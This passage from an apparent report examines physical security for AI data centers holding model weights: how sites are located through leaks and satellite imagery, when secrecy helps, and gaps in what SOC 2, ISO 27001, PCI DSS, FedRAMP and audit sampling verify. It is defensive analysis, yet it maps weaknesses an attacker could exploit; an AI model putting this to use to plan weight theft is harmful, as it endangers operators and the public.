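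The leak also showed where AWS rented space, which is harder to learn from permits or satellite images. Six of AWS's eight Sydney sites were in colocation buildings, according to iTnews' *AWS Sydney data centre locations leaked*.

The list was almost three years old when WikiLeaks published it, but most of the addresses were probably still correct because companies seldom move a data center. The contacts and delivery rules would have gone out of date sooner. In late 2023, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, also began leaking data center locations, according to Data Center Dynamics.

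### Mapping AI data centers from above

The research organization Epoch AI publishes a database of 96 AI data centers, including the largest known. It covered only 13 when it launched in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually start their search for a data center with a news report, company announcement or permit. If that source gives only a rough location, such as a county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and large new buildings. Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation help them tell a data center from a warehouse.

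An unbranded building can still be easy to recognize if its owner uses the same design elsewhere. The researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and identified them by comparing buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana.

Epoch AI then estimates how much power the computers can use. It counts the cooling units, multiplies by the estimated capacity of each one, and divides by a factor that allows for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it estimated the capacity of the seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts. Calculating the capacity from the water flow in a permit document gives about 212 megawatts.

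Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so if it estimated 100 megawatts, the true value would usually be between about 70 and 140 megawatts. It also adjusted its cooling model using some of the same data it used to check the model, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for the building's size. These errors matter little to an attacker, who needs the address more than the power capacity.

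Epoch AI estimates that its project covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The project concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the remaining capacity isn't necessarily hidden.

Satellites are better at checking a known location than at searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even a very large data center may look too generic to identify without prior leads, and that smaller ones may be inside ordinary commercial buildings. Thermal images can add evidence that equipment is running. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details as small as 3.5 meters.

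### How long each secret lasts

Besides the location of a site, an operator may want to hide who the tenant is, how the inside is laid out, and which hall holds which model at a given time. Nobody has measured how long such secrets last, so these are rough judgments:

| Secret | Rented cage | Gigawatt campus |
|---|---|---|
| Where the site is | The building's address is public from the start | Usually public before the servers arrive |
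| Who the tenant is | Possibly years | Often public from the start, though each tenant's share may stay secret |
| The layout inside | Until a neighbor or technician describes it | Partly visible during construction; security details may last years |
| Which hall holds which model | About as long as the tenant's identity, if the cage runs one model | Until an insider reveals it, but the operator can then move the model |

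The location of a gigawatt campus almost certainly can't stay secret for long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that land clearing is visible in satellite images. The companies often reveal the tenant too. Epoch AI lists the most powerful site it knows of as "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle", after the AI developer, the owner and the town in Indiana.

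A cage is much easier to hide because renting one doesn't change the outside of the building. The developer's name may appear only in a contract, a badge system and a few shipping records. But many people, including the landlord's staff, can see these records. The 2018 leak shows that a list kept for convenience can expose dozens of tenancies at once.

Construction also exposes some of a campus's layout. The Federation of American Scientists says that images of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold. Anyone can still look up those images after the roof is on, and permit applications sometimes include blueprints. Neither the images nor the blueprints are likely to show where the guards wait or which doors have alarms.

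The last secret, which halls hold the weights, is the most useful one for protecting them, and satellite images can't reveal it. It helps less when more halls hold copies. If one hall out of 20 holds a model, an attacker who chooses a hall at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If ten halls run the model for users, the chance is 50%. Secrecy therefore protects an unreleased model on a few racks better than a popular one, or one whose training takes up the whole campus.

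### Kerckhoffs's principle applied to buildings

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a rule that security engineers still use. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* explains that a cipher's security should depend only on keeping the key secret, not the method. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system."

Johnston's *Physical Security Maxims* (2008) applies the rule to physical security and concludes that relying on long-term secrets is "not a good idea". Johnston, who assessed security weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, calls his maxims tongue-in-cheek but "essentially correct 80-90% of the time". He gives no data for that figure, though the AWS leak fits his claim that organizations can't keep secrets.

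*Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. People can use different keys at different times and places, which limits the damage if one leaks. They can also calculate how hard a random key would be to guess.

Unlike a cryptographic key, a data center's address is hard to change after a leak. Under Epoch AI's cost model, the land, buildings and utility work for one gigawatt of computing cost about $12 billion. The owner also can't calculate how long an attacker would take to find the site. The hall that holds a particular model is more like a key, because the operator can move the model to a different hall.

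The case for secrecy is that physical attacks differ from attacks on ciphers and software. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but later ones will hear about it and walk around it. But if the owner keeps digging new pits and filling in old ones, each trespasser is in the same position as the first. Swire, a law professor and former White House privacy official, expects secrecy to be less useful in computing because attackers can try repeatedly and share what they learn.

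A data center is more like the pit than a website. A hacker can probe a website thousands of times from another country, while someone who tries a data center's doors may be arrested on the first attempt. According to CITP, Swire's later paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) argues that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. Hidden cameras are especially likely to stay useful, since a failed intruder may never learn where they were.

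Secrecy can therefore make an attack harder to plan. An attacker who doesn't know the layout or which hall to target has to watch the site, recruit an employee or pose as a contractor. Each of these takes time and gives someone a chance to notice. But this helps only if guards are looking for such behavior and the doors and alarms work. Once intruders have reached the right rack, secrecy about its location no longer slows them down.

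Finding a site already takes little effort and is probably getting easier. Cleanview needed three people for most of a summer to build its first list of more than 500 projects. Epoch AI now uses AI tools to search permit databases, and anyone else can do the same.

States have even less trouble finding data centers. On April 3, 2026, about a month after Iranian drones hit AWS sites in the Middle East, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abu Dhabi. The video switched from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage of the campus, according to the technology news site TNW (2026), with the on-screen text "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centers as "costly to conceal," and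 the video supports that description, though it doesn't prove that Iran knew anything about the inside.

Secrecy about the site is weakest against the attackers with the most resources to steal and use a frontier model. A state may find an employee who already knows the layout, which a burglar would have to work out.

### What secrecy costs everyone else

Neighbors have good reasons to know what a data center is running. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 in April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. In 2026, reporters flew a thermal drone over DataOne, an AI data center in Vineland, New Jersey, and found it using dozens of generators without permits, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating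 federal law'*. Both sites' locations were known, but residents could not have learned what was running there from permits alone.

Firefighters need more detail than neighbors do, including where the operator keeps fuel and batteries and how to cut the power. The operator can give the fire department these details without publishing them. A cover name could still confuse a dispatcher who hasn't heard it. At an unmanned site like those on the 2018 list, there may be nobody to let the crew in.

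Secrecy can also protect a company from criticism more than it protects the building from attack. Schneier (2003), in *Locks and Full Disclosure*, describes a way to defeat master-key locks that locksmiths and criminals had known for over a century but nobody discussed in public. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society. A data center operator could cite security to withhold embarrassing facts.

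Images taken by outsiders can reveal errors in what companies publish. In April 2025, Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, according to a report by the Federation of American Scientists. The report also suggests using satellites to help verify future international agreements on AI, which would be harder if companies learned to disguise their campuses.

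Most of this scrutiny requires knowing a site's location, owner and outdoor equipment, which a large campus can hardly hide. It seldom requires knowing where the alarms are or which hall a model runs in. Operators could therefore be much more open about the outside of their campuses and still keep secret the details most useful to a thief.

Customers couldn't learn from that kind of openness whether the locks and guards inside work. Files.com, which doesn't know where its servers are, says it relies on outside audits, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for that assurance.

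## What SOC 2, ISO 27001, PCI DSS and FedRAMP require of a building

In the outside audits that customers like Files.com rely on, an auditor checks a company against a particular standard. The company can pass without having a security measure that the standard doesn't require. Four standards are common at data centers:

| Standard | Purpose | Who issues the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | To tell a service company's customers whether its controls meet set criteria | An accounting firm | A report with the accountant's opinion |
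| ISO/IEC 27001 | To make an organization manage its information security systematically | A certification body | A certificate, usually valid for three years |
| PCI DSS | To protect payment card data | A qualified assessor, or the company itself if it is allowed to self-assess | An Attestation of Compliance |
| FedRAMP | To let US agencies use commercial cloud services | FedRAMP, usually after an independent assessment | A certification in one of four classes |

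### SOC 2: the company writes the controls

The criteria for SOC 2 come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Two criteria in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) deal directly with buildings and equipment:

- CC6.4 requires the company to restrict physical access to its facilities and protected information to authorized personnel.
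- CC6.5 requires the company to keep protecting equipment until it has reduced the ability to read or recover the data on it.

Colby's *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023) explains that a 2022 revision changed AICPA's guidance but not the criteria. That edition was still the one AICPA offered on November 1, 2026, when Open Security Architecture downloaded it for *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

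Neither criterion mentions fences, locks, cameras or guards. The company writes its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they give reasonable assurance that the company will meet its objectives. AICPA's *Mapping* (2023) therefore calls the criteria "outcome-based". In a SOC 2 audit, the objectives come largely from the company's promises to customers in contracts and public statements.

Two companies with very different entry controls can therefore both meet CC6.4. One might promise biometric checks and an access control vestibule, while the other might promise only that authorized staff can enter, and have a guard compare each visitor's driver's license with a printed list. Both can get a report without exceptions if they do what they promised. An AI developer can negotiate a stronger promise for its own halls, but it then needs to check that the audit covers that promise as well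 as the ones made to every customer.

The AICPA gives more detailed guidance in what it calls points of focus. For CC6.4, these include approving access, removing it when someone no longer needs it, and reviewing it periodically. Cloudaware's *CC6.4-3 Recovers Physical Devices* lists another, recovering badges and laptops from people who leave.

The SOC 2 guidance most relevant to model weights is under CC7.2, the criterion on monitoring. Its "points of focus" suggest measures to detect breached physical barriers, unauthorized actions by authorized people, and newly connected hardware. These would cover a technician who attaches a spying device to a server during a repair. But AICPA doesn't require anyone to assess whether a company addresses each point of focus, so a company can pass without showing that it would detect such a device.

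Control labels can also be misleading. Microsoft numbers its physical controls for SOC 2 from PE-1 to PE-8, which resemble the numbers in NIST's catalogue of security controls. But Microsoft's PE-3 is a review of who has access, while NIST's PE-3 covers the checks at gates and doors. Microsoft's PE-8 is incident response, and NIST's is visitor records. A customer comparing a SOC 2 report with a FedRAMP package has to match controls by their text, not their numbers.

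### ISO/IEC 27001: the company chooses which controls apply

ISO/IEC 27001 certifies how an organization manages information security, rather than a building. The organization has to assess its risks, choose controls to reduce them, and keep checking that they work. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls to consider. The 14 in section 7 are physical, and they cover:

- perimeters, entry, and the protection of offices, rooms and facilities (7.1 to 7.3)
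- monitoring for intruders, and protection against physical and environmental threats (7.4 and 7.5)
- working in secure areas, and keeping desks and screens clear (7.6 and 7.7)
- the placement of equipment, assets taken off-site, and storage media (7.8 to 7.10)
- power and other utilities, cabling, and maintenance (7.11 to 7.13)
- secure disposal or reuse of equipment (7.14)

Most of ISO 27001's physical controls are a sentence long. Control 7.1 requires the organization to define and use security perimeters, but a perimeter can be a fence or the wall of a room. Control 7.2 requires "appropriate" entry controls. Control 7.4, which was new in 2022, requires continuous monitoring of the premises for unauthorized access, but doesn't specify how quickly anyone has to respond.

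A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives much more practical advice, such as keeping a log of everyone who enters and considering electromagnetic shielding. But organizations get certified against ISO/IEC 27001, so they can treat this advice as optional.

Under ISO 27001, the organization records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, explains why, and notes whether each is in place. It must also justify leaving out any control in Annex A. A data center operator would struggle to justify leaving out entry controls. It would be much easier to include a weak version, such as a single badge reader.

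The statement of applicability is therefore more useful to a customer than the certificate, although it may do little more than list control titles with brief reasons. Microsoft makes Azure's statement available, but it lists the physical controls under "A.11", their heading in the 2013 edition of ISO 27001. Certificates under that edition expired by the end of October 2025, so a customer should ask for the current statement.

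### PCI DSS: fixed rules for visitors and records

The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the major card companies, publishes PCI DSS. Requirement 9 of version 4.0.1 covers physical access to the cardholder data environment, meaning the systems that handle payment card data and those connected to them. WithPCI's *Requirement 9* lists its five parts: documented responsibilities, entry to facilities, access for staff and visitors, storage media, and card readers.

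The basic entry rule is no stricter than ISO's. WithPCI's *9.2.1 Appropriate facility entry controls are in place* quotes it as requiring "appropriate facility entry controls" to restrict physical access to the systems. The rules for sensitive areas, which include server rooms, are much more specific. The company has to:

- monitor every entry and exit point with cameras, an access control system, or both
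- protect the monitoring equipment from tampering
- review the data it collects and compare it with other records of entry
- keep the data for at least three months, unless the law prevents it

Staff may enter sensitive areas only if their jobs require it, and their access must end immediately when they leave the company. Visitors need approval before they enter and an escort at all times. Their badges must expire and look different from staff badges. The company must keep a visitor log for at least three months, with each visitor's name and organization, the date and time of the visit, and who approved it.

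Google's 30-day limit for video doesn't necessarily break the three-month rule, because the company can choose between cameras and an access control system. Google could comply by keeping its badge records for at least three months.

Requirement 9 also has some rules against tampering. myctrl.tools' *9 Restrict Physical Access to Cardholder Data* lists restrictions on publicly accessible network jacks and physical access to networking equipment, which make it harder for a visitor to plug in a device. Companies must regularly inspect the card readers in their shops for tampering or substitution, because criminals have often fitted readers with devices that copy cards. Requirement 9 does not require similar inspections of servers.

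PCI DSS version 4.0.1 lets companies meet many requirements with controls they design themselves, if they can show an assessor that those controls achieve the same objectives. This gives companies with strong security more freedom, but it makes compliant buildings harder to compare.

A company that processes card payments on AWS uses AWS's Attestation of Compliance as evidence of physical security instead of sending its own assessor to AWS's buildings. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2025) defines this attestation as the official form for attesting to the results of an assessment. According to AWS, customers inherit its physical controls for entry and for staff and visitor access, which means they rely on AWS to operate those controls and don't test them themselves. The attestation can be less useful to an AI developer, because a hall that holds only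 AI accelerators may handle no card data.

### FedRAMP: a long list with blanks to fill in

FedRAMP takes its physical requirements from the Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) family in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The family has 51 controls and enhancements (optional additions to a control), and FedRAMP selects some of them for each certification level. It used to call these levels Low, Moderate and High but now calls them Classes B, C and D, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It has also added a Class A for companies working toward a higher class.

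FedRAMP (2026) requires 10 of the 51 at Class B, 19 at Class C and 26 at Class D. At Class C, the former Moderate level, a provider has to:

- keep a list of people allowed into the facility, review it, and remove people who no longer need access (PE-2)
- check each person's authorization at the door, keep entry logs, and secure its keys (PE-3)
- control access to network cables inside the building (PE-4)
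- monitor the facility with intrusion alarms and surveillance equipment (PE-6 and PE-6(1))
- keep and review visitor records (PE-8)
- control and record equipment entering and leaving (PE-16)

Class B doesn't include the rule on cables or the one requiring alarms and surveillance equipment.

Class D, the former High level, adds only seven PE controls. It requires access checks and monitoring for the system itself as well as the facility, which could mean a second check at the server room. It also requires automated visitor records and a layout that limits opportunities for unauthorized access. The other three cover backup power, temperature alarms and water leaks. Of the 26 PE controls at Class D, 12 are about power, lighting, fire, temperature or water, so much of the list protects availability rather than confidentiality.

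Some of the most useful controls for model weights are in other families. Classes C and D require providers to inspect maintenance tools, which could catch malicious software on a contractor's diagnostic laptop. All three classes require inspections of systems or components for tampering, and Class D adds a tamper protection program. Class D providers must also correlate computer logs with physical monitoring. This could reveal, for example, that someone connected a device to a server while a particular technician was in the room. AWS says it correlates these records "on an as-needed basis", so it may not do so until someone suspects a problem.

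Many of the controls in FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* contain blanks that the provider fills in, including eight in PE-3 alone. The provider decides which entrances to control, which ones to keep logs for, when to escort visitors, and how often to count its keys. A FedRAMP-certified provider could therefore let some visitors walk around unescorted, which PCI DSS wouldn't allow in a sensitive area.

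### Controls that no FedRAMP baseline includes

A baseline is the set of controls that FedRAMP requires for a class. Three PE enhancements and controls that would matter for model weights are in none of them:

| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| PE-2(3) | Only people with a security clearance, formal authorization or need for all the information in the system may enter without an escort |
| PE-3(8) | Access control vestibules at locations the provider chooses |
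| PE-19 | Protection against information leaking through electromagnetic signals |

Without PE-2(3), a technician with no clearance and no need to see customer data can work alone beside the servers, even at Class D. He needs permission to enter, but it doesn't have to depend on how sensitive the data is.

The baselines also leave out round-the-clock guards (PE-3(3)), lockable casings (PE-3(4)), and physical barriers such as bollards (PE-3(7)). They omit PE-3(2), which requires checks for people carrying out information or equipment, so Google and Microsoft exceed FedRAMP's requirements when they use metal detectors at the exit from the server floor.

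These controls are also missing from NIST's own High baseline, so FedRAMP didn't remove them. grokify's *PE* lists the 25 PE controls in that baseline, to which FedRAMP adds only PE-14(2), the alarm for changes in temperature and similar conditions. PE-19 is found mainly on national security systems, according to trackr.live's *PE — Physical and Environmental Protection*. An organization can still add any of these controls voluntarily, or a customer can require them in a contract.

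### What FedRAMP's redesign changes

FedRAMP is replacing Rev5, its established route to certification, with a more automated one called 20x. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives June 11, 2027, as the last day for new Rev5 certifications. Existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

Rev5 is also changing. FedRAMP used to set many of the values that NIST's controls leave blank. For example, myctrl.tools' *PE-1* shows that providers had to review their physical security policy at least annually. FedRAMP has now removed most of these values, including all those in the PE family, and expects providers to set their own. Providers can already adopt the new rules, and enforcement begins on January 1, 2027, with a grace period until each provider's next assessment.

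FedRAMP argues that providers should compete on quality instead of choosing the maximum it allows. That is reasonable for companies that already do more than the minimum, but a provider can now choose a weaker value than before, such as reviewing its access list once every two years. An agency has to notice this in the provider's Security Decision Record, which replaces the system security plan.

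The change to 20x could matter more. Providers on this route mainly have to meet Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of outcomes such as reviewing logs or encrypting information. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 of them and links nearly all to related NIST controls, none of which is in the PE family. FedRAMP added dozens of links in October 2026, but none to PE controls.

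This made sense in the first 20x pilot because FedRAMP (2025) limited the pilot to services running on a cloud that already had FedRAMP authorization. The cloud provider had therefore shown that its buildings met the PE controls. It makes less sense for a company that owns the buildings. If a hyperscaler moves its whole cloud to 20x, no indicator will directly require evidence about its doors, guards or cameras.

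That hasn't happened yet at Class D, the highest level. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026* reports that Class D remains on Rev5, with a 20x pilot planned for the first half of fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to March 2027). FedRAMP could add physical indicators before then, or require physical evidence through other rules.

Buildings may be hard to fit into the new system. FedRAMP requires at least two automated checks for each indicator at Class C and four at Class D. Software can easily check whether an access list is up to date or a door alarm is connected, but it can't easily check whether a guard lets friends in without badges or someone has cut a hole in a fence.

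Class A depends even more on other standards. A provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past 12 months, and the FedRAMP rules it must also follow include no PE controls. For such a provider, the evidence about the building may cover only CC6.4 and the controls the company wrote to meet it.

### Who may enter the server floor, and how the company records it

Access to the server floor is a good requirement for comparing the four standards, because all of them cover it:

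| Standard | Who may enter | Record the company must keep | Minimum time it must keep the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Authorized personnel | Set by the company's own controls | Set by the company |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | People allowed by the company's entry rules | Set by the company's own controls | Set by the company |
| PCI DSS | Staff whose jobs require it, and approved visitors with an escort | Video or access system data, and a visitor log | Three months |
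| FedRAMP Moderate and High | People on the approved list, and visitors, with an escort when the provider's rules require one | Entry logs and visitor records | Set by the provider for visitor records; none given for entry logs |

Suppose a technician enters a server floor on March 1, and the company first suspects a theft on July 1. Under PCI DSS, the company could have deleted its record of the visit at the start of June. Under the other standards, the record would still exist only if the company had chosen to keep it for at least four months.

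Video is likely to disappear first. Microsoft's 90-day minimum would end on May 30. AWS keeps images from its server room entrances "according to legal and compliance requirements", but gives no period. If PCI DSS is the only requirement with a fixed period, AWS might keep them for only three months. FedRAMP's catalogue has a control, PE-6(3), that requires the provider to set a retention period for video, but it isn't in any baseline.

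PCI DSS is the strictest of the four about visitors and records, although its purpose is to protect card numbers. FedRAMP High covers more of what people do after they enter, such as the tools they use and the equipment they remove. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 can match either one only if the company writes strong controls for itself.

### What none of the four requires

The table below covers six measures that could help protect a building holding frontier model weights. "Left to the company" means a general requirement could include the measure but doesn't make it compulsory.

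| Measure | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | PCI DSS, Requirement 9 | FedRAMP High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| Vehicle barrier | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company; PE-3(7) is in no baseline |
| Single-person entry | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company; PE-3(8) is in no baseline |
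| Guard response time | Left to the company | Left to the company | Absent | Left to the company |
| Protection against signal leakage | Absent | Left to the company | Absent | Absent; PE-19 is in no baseline |
| Two-person access | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |

None of the four standards requires any of the measures, partly because they have to suit many kinds of organization. A company with one server room on the tenth floor of an office tower, for example, can't build a fence around it and doesn't need barriers to stop a truck.

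Many data centers have several of these measures anyway. Google uses single-person doors, and QTS has crash-rated fences at its government sites. But a customer can't learn this from the name of a standard on a company's website, and has to read the company's own controls in the full audit report, if the company will share it.

For protection against a break-in, the most serious omission is a required response time. FedRAMP's PE-6 requires providers to monitor access so that they can detect and respond to incidents, and SOC 2 also requires a response. But none of the four standards requires a company to show that its guards would arrive before an intruder could get through the remaining barriers.

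Signal leakage is mainly a concern when the attacker is a state, since few others have the skill and equipment to exploit it. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that current data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against it outside classified settings. The review covers NIST's catalogue, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, among others. It describes them as effective for their intended environments, but not designed for AI training.

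The review recommends starting with NIST's High baseline and adding controls for AI, as the draft SL5 standard does. A developer could do something similar in its contract with a data center. It could cite PE-3(8) for vestibules, PE-2(3) for escorts and PE-19 for signal leakage, and specify any details those controls leave open. It would have to write its own clauses for guard response times and two-person access, because the PE family sets no time limit for guards to respond and has no two-person rule for entering a room.

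## How auditors test physical controls, and what a clean report leaves unproved

An auditor checks whether a company followed its own written controls. The most detailed public example for data centers is Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services*, in which the audit firm Schellman examined the colocation company's 18 German sites for all of 2023.

### From scope to opinion

The company being audited decides much of what the audit covers. Digital Realty limited its report to five services: space, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It chose to be audited against SOC 2's criteria for security and availability, but not those for confidentiality. Its auditor, Schellman, judged its controls against promises the company itself had made. For physical security, Digital Realty promised to maintain "commercially reasonable industry standards", which is a much lower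 bar than keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

A customer also has to check which buildings are in scope. Schellman observed the access systems at each of the 18 sites. It checked some centrally managed controls, such as reviews of who can log in to those systems, at a sample of sites. Hyperscalers' public reports are less specific. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), a summary that leaves out the auditor's individual tests, lists regions and cities rather than buildings. It covers the year from October 2023, but includes the Calgary and Tel Aviv regions only from February 15, 2024. A new AI campus could similarly run for months before an audit covers it.

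Schellman used three kinds of test:

- **Inquiry:** asking staff how they carry out a control
- **Observation:** watching them do it, or looking at the equipment
- **Inspection:** reading records, policies and system settings

Inquiry is the weakest of these methods, because staff may describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do. Schellman watched the visitor process and read the written procedures to check that escorted visitors hand back their badges each day. To check how Digital Realty disposes of storage media, it read the policy and inspected one example ticket. AWS says its outside auditors may also review camera footage, test electronic access devices and examine equipment, depending on the audit.

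If a test shows that a control failed, the auditor records an exception. The auditor can still give a clean opinion despite a few exceptions, because the opinion is about whether the controls met the criteria "in all material respects". A customer should read the individual results as well as the opinion. Schellman noted no exceptions for the seven controls under CC6.4, the SOC 2 criterion on physical access. It signed its clean opinion on March 19, 2024, eleven weeks after the period ended.

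### One control, its test and its result

One of those seven controls, CC6.4.4, covers people who leave the company:

| Part | What Digital Realty's report contains |
|---|---|
| Control | The human resources department files a ticket, and the corporate security team revokes the person's physical access "within one business day of notification" |
| Test | Schellman inspected the tickets and "data center access listings for a sample" of employees and contractors who left in 2023 |
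| Result | "No exceptions noted." |

Schellman's test was fairly strong because it covered the access lists as well as the tickets, so a manager couldn't pass it by closing a ticket but leaving the badge active.

CC6.4.4 has two gaps. The one-day limit starts when human resources notifies the security team, not when the person leaves, so Digital Realty can meet the deadline even if human resources files the ticket two weeks late. The control also covers only Digital Realty's own employees and contractors. Tenants have to report their own departures, and their staff may hold most of the badges in a colocation building, so a perfect result would leave many former badge holders unchecked.

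### What a sample can miss

Schellman doesn't give the size of its samples. Suppose a company was late in removing access for 5% of all departures, and an auditor checks 25 departures chosen at random. The chance that the auditor finds no late removals, and so gives the company a clean result, is 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or about 28%.

The chance of a clean result depends on the share of late removals and the size of the sample:

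| Share of removals that were late | Chance that a sample of 25 shows none | Chance that a sample of 60 shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

A small sample will usually reveal widespread neglect but can easily miss rare failures. An auditor who finds no failures in a sample of 25 can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 11%. If access is removed late for 2% of departures, the auditor would need to check 149 departures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one late removal.

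An attacker may need only one failure. If a company forgot to deactivate the badge of one worker out of 1,000 who left, a random sample of 25 departures would miss it 97.5% of the time.

These calculations assume that the auditor chooses at random and recognizes every late removal. The table also assumes that there are far more departures than the auditor checks. If there were only 100 departures and five removals were late, the chance of missing all five would be 23% instead of 28%. Schellman's methods include choosing items by judgment, so the formula doesn't apply exactly to its report. Judgment could work better than random selection if the auditor picks the riskiest cases, or worse if the auditor picks those easiest to check.

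The list of departures also has to be complete. Schellman used lists generated by the company's systems where possible, which makes it harder for someone to leave out an awkward case. But if nobody recorded that a contractor had left, he won't be on the list and can't appear in the sample.

Combining several sites in one sample can also hide a bad one. Suppose 18 sites have equal numbers of departures, and one site removes access late for half of its leavers while the others are always on time. Only 2.8% of all removals are late, so a sample of 25 has about a 49% chance of including none of them. In that case, a developer whose weights are at the bad site would have a clean report.

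### Assurance along a chain of companies

An AI developer that rents servers in the cloud relies on the cloud provider's physical controls. OpenAI's *Security Measures*, part of its contract terms, promises customers annual outside audits, including SOC 2 Type II, and "industry best practices" for controlling physical access. Where OpenAI rents its servers, much of the evidence that physical access is controlled this way has to come from audits of the provider.

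Auditors commonly handle this with a carve-out, in which they leave the provider's controls out of the examination and assume that those controls work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is a public example. It holds confidential information about unreleased models, sometimes including the fact that they exist, and hosts its testing platform largely on AWS. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) leaves the physical security of its servers to AWS. The auditor didn't evaluate AWS's controls, and its opinion depends on AWS having applied them.

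METR reviews AWS's audit reports at least once a year. This is sensible for an organization of about 30 people that can't inspect the data centers itself, but it adds no new evidence about their physical security. METR's own report is a Type 1, so the auditor assessed only the design of METR's controls, as of August 1, 2025. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) says the reports it announces cover April 2025 to March 2026, which includes METR's August 1 date.

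Longer chains are harder to check. Oracle Database@Azure, for example, is an Oracle database service that runs inside Microsoft's data centers. It isn't an AI service, but its public documents show how each company relies on the next:

| Company | Evidence | Dates | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | SOC 3 report | April 1 to September 30, 2024 | Oracle's controls, but not Microsoft's buildings |
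| Microsoft | SOC 2 report | Dated February 18, 2025 | Eight physical controls at its data centers |
| Landlord, if Microsoft leases the building | The landlord's own report | Set by the landlord | The doors, guards and cameras that the landlord operates |

Oracle's *System and Organization Controls (SOC 3) Report* (2024) excludes Microsoft from its scope and doesn't disclose Microsoft's actual controls. EY CertifyPoint, in a certificate for Oracle's cloud, says Azure is responsible for physical security at the Microsoft sites. An Oracle customer using those sites therefore has to get Microsoft's report. About 40% of Microsoft's capacity is in colocation buildings, so the customer may need a landlord's report too.

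The public documents don't name a landlord, but Digital Realty's German report shows how the dates could differ. It covers 2023, so it ends three months before Oracle's period begins. On the same schedule, the report for 2024 would come out in about March 2025, more than five months after Oracle's period ended. Other landlords use different reporting years, and Flexential's *Independent Service Auditor's SOC 3 Report* covers November 2022 to October 2023.

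Cloud providers partly fill these gaps with letters covering the time since their last audit period. AWS and Google issue them monthly. Google Cloud writes its own letters, according to its *SOC 1* page, so they are the company's statements rather than an auditor's findings.

A colocation company may itself rely on another company for physical security, as ColoHouse did on Digital Realty in 2018. Each extra company adds another report that the customer has to find and that could be wrong. If three reports each had a 90% chance of being right about the controls they cover, and their errors were independent, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

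It can also be hard to see that one audit relies on another. Nearly all of Oracle's own cloud capacity is in colocation buildings, but Microsoft is the only outside company that Oracle lists as carved out. Oracle presumably covers its other landlords through its checks on suppliers. According to Oracle's *Physical and Environmental Security*, its data center team evaluates those suppliers using the suppliers' own ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations. Oracle's auditor may therefore be checking that Oracle reviewed a landlord's report, rather than testing the landlord's physical controls.

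AWS's 2024 report covers Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies, but the models themselves "are not included in the design of the controls". The data centers that run the models can still be in scope, but a developer can't use the report as evidence that AWS designed any of the controls to protect model weights.

### A working control can still fail against an attacker

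AWS tells customers that an independent auditor validates the "presence and operation" of its data center controls. An audit can show both without showing that a capable attacker would fail to get in.

Digital Realty's report illustrates the difference:

| Control | What Schellman did | What a test attack could show |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor entry | Observed the access systems at each site | Whether someone could follow an employee in or use a borrowed badge |
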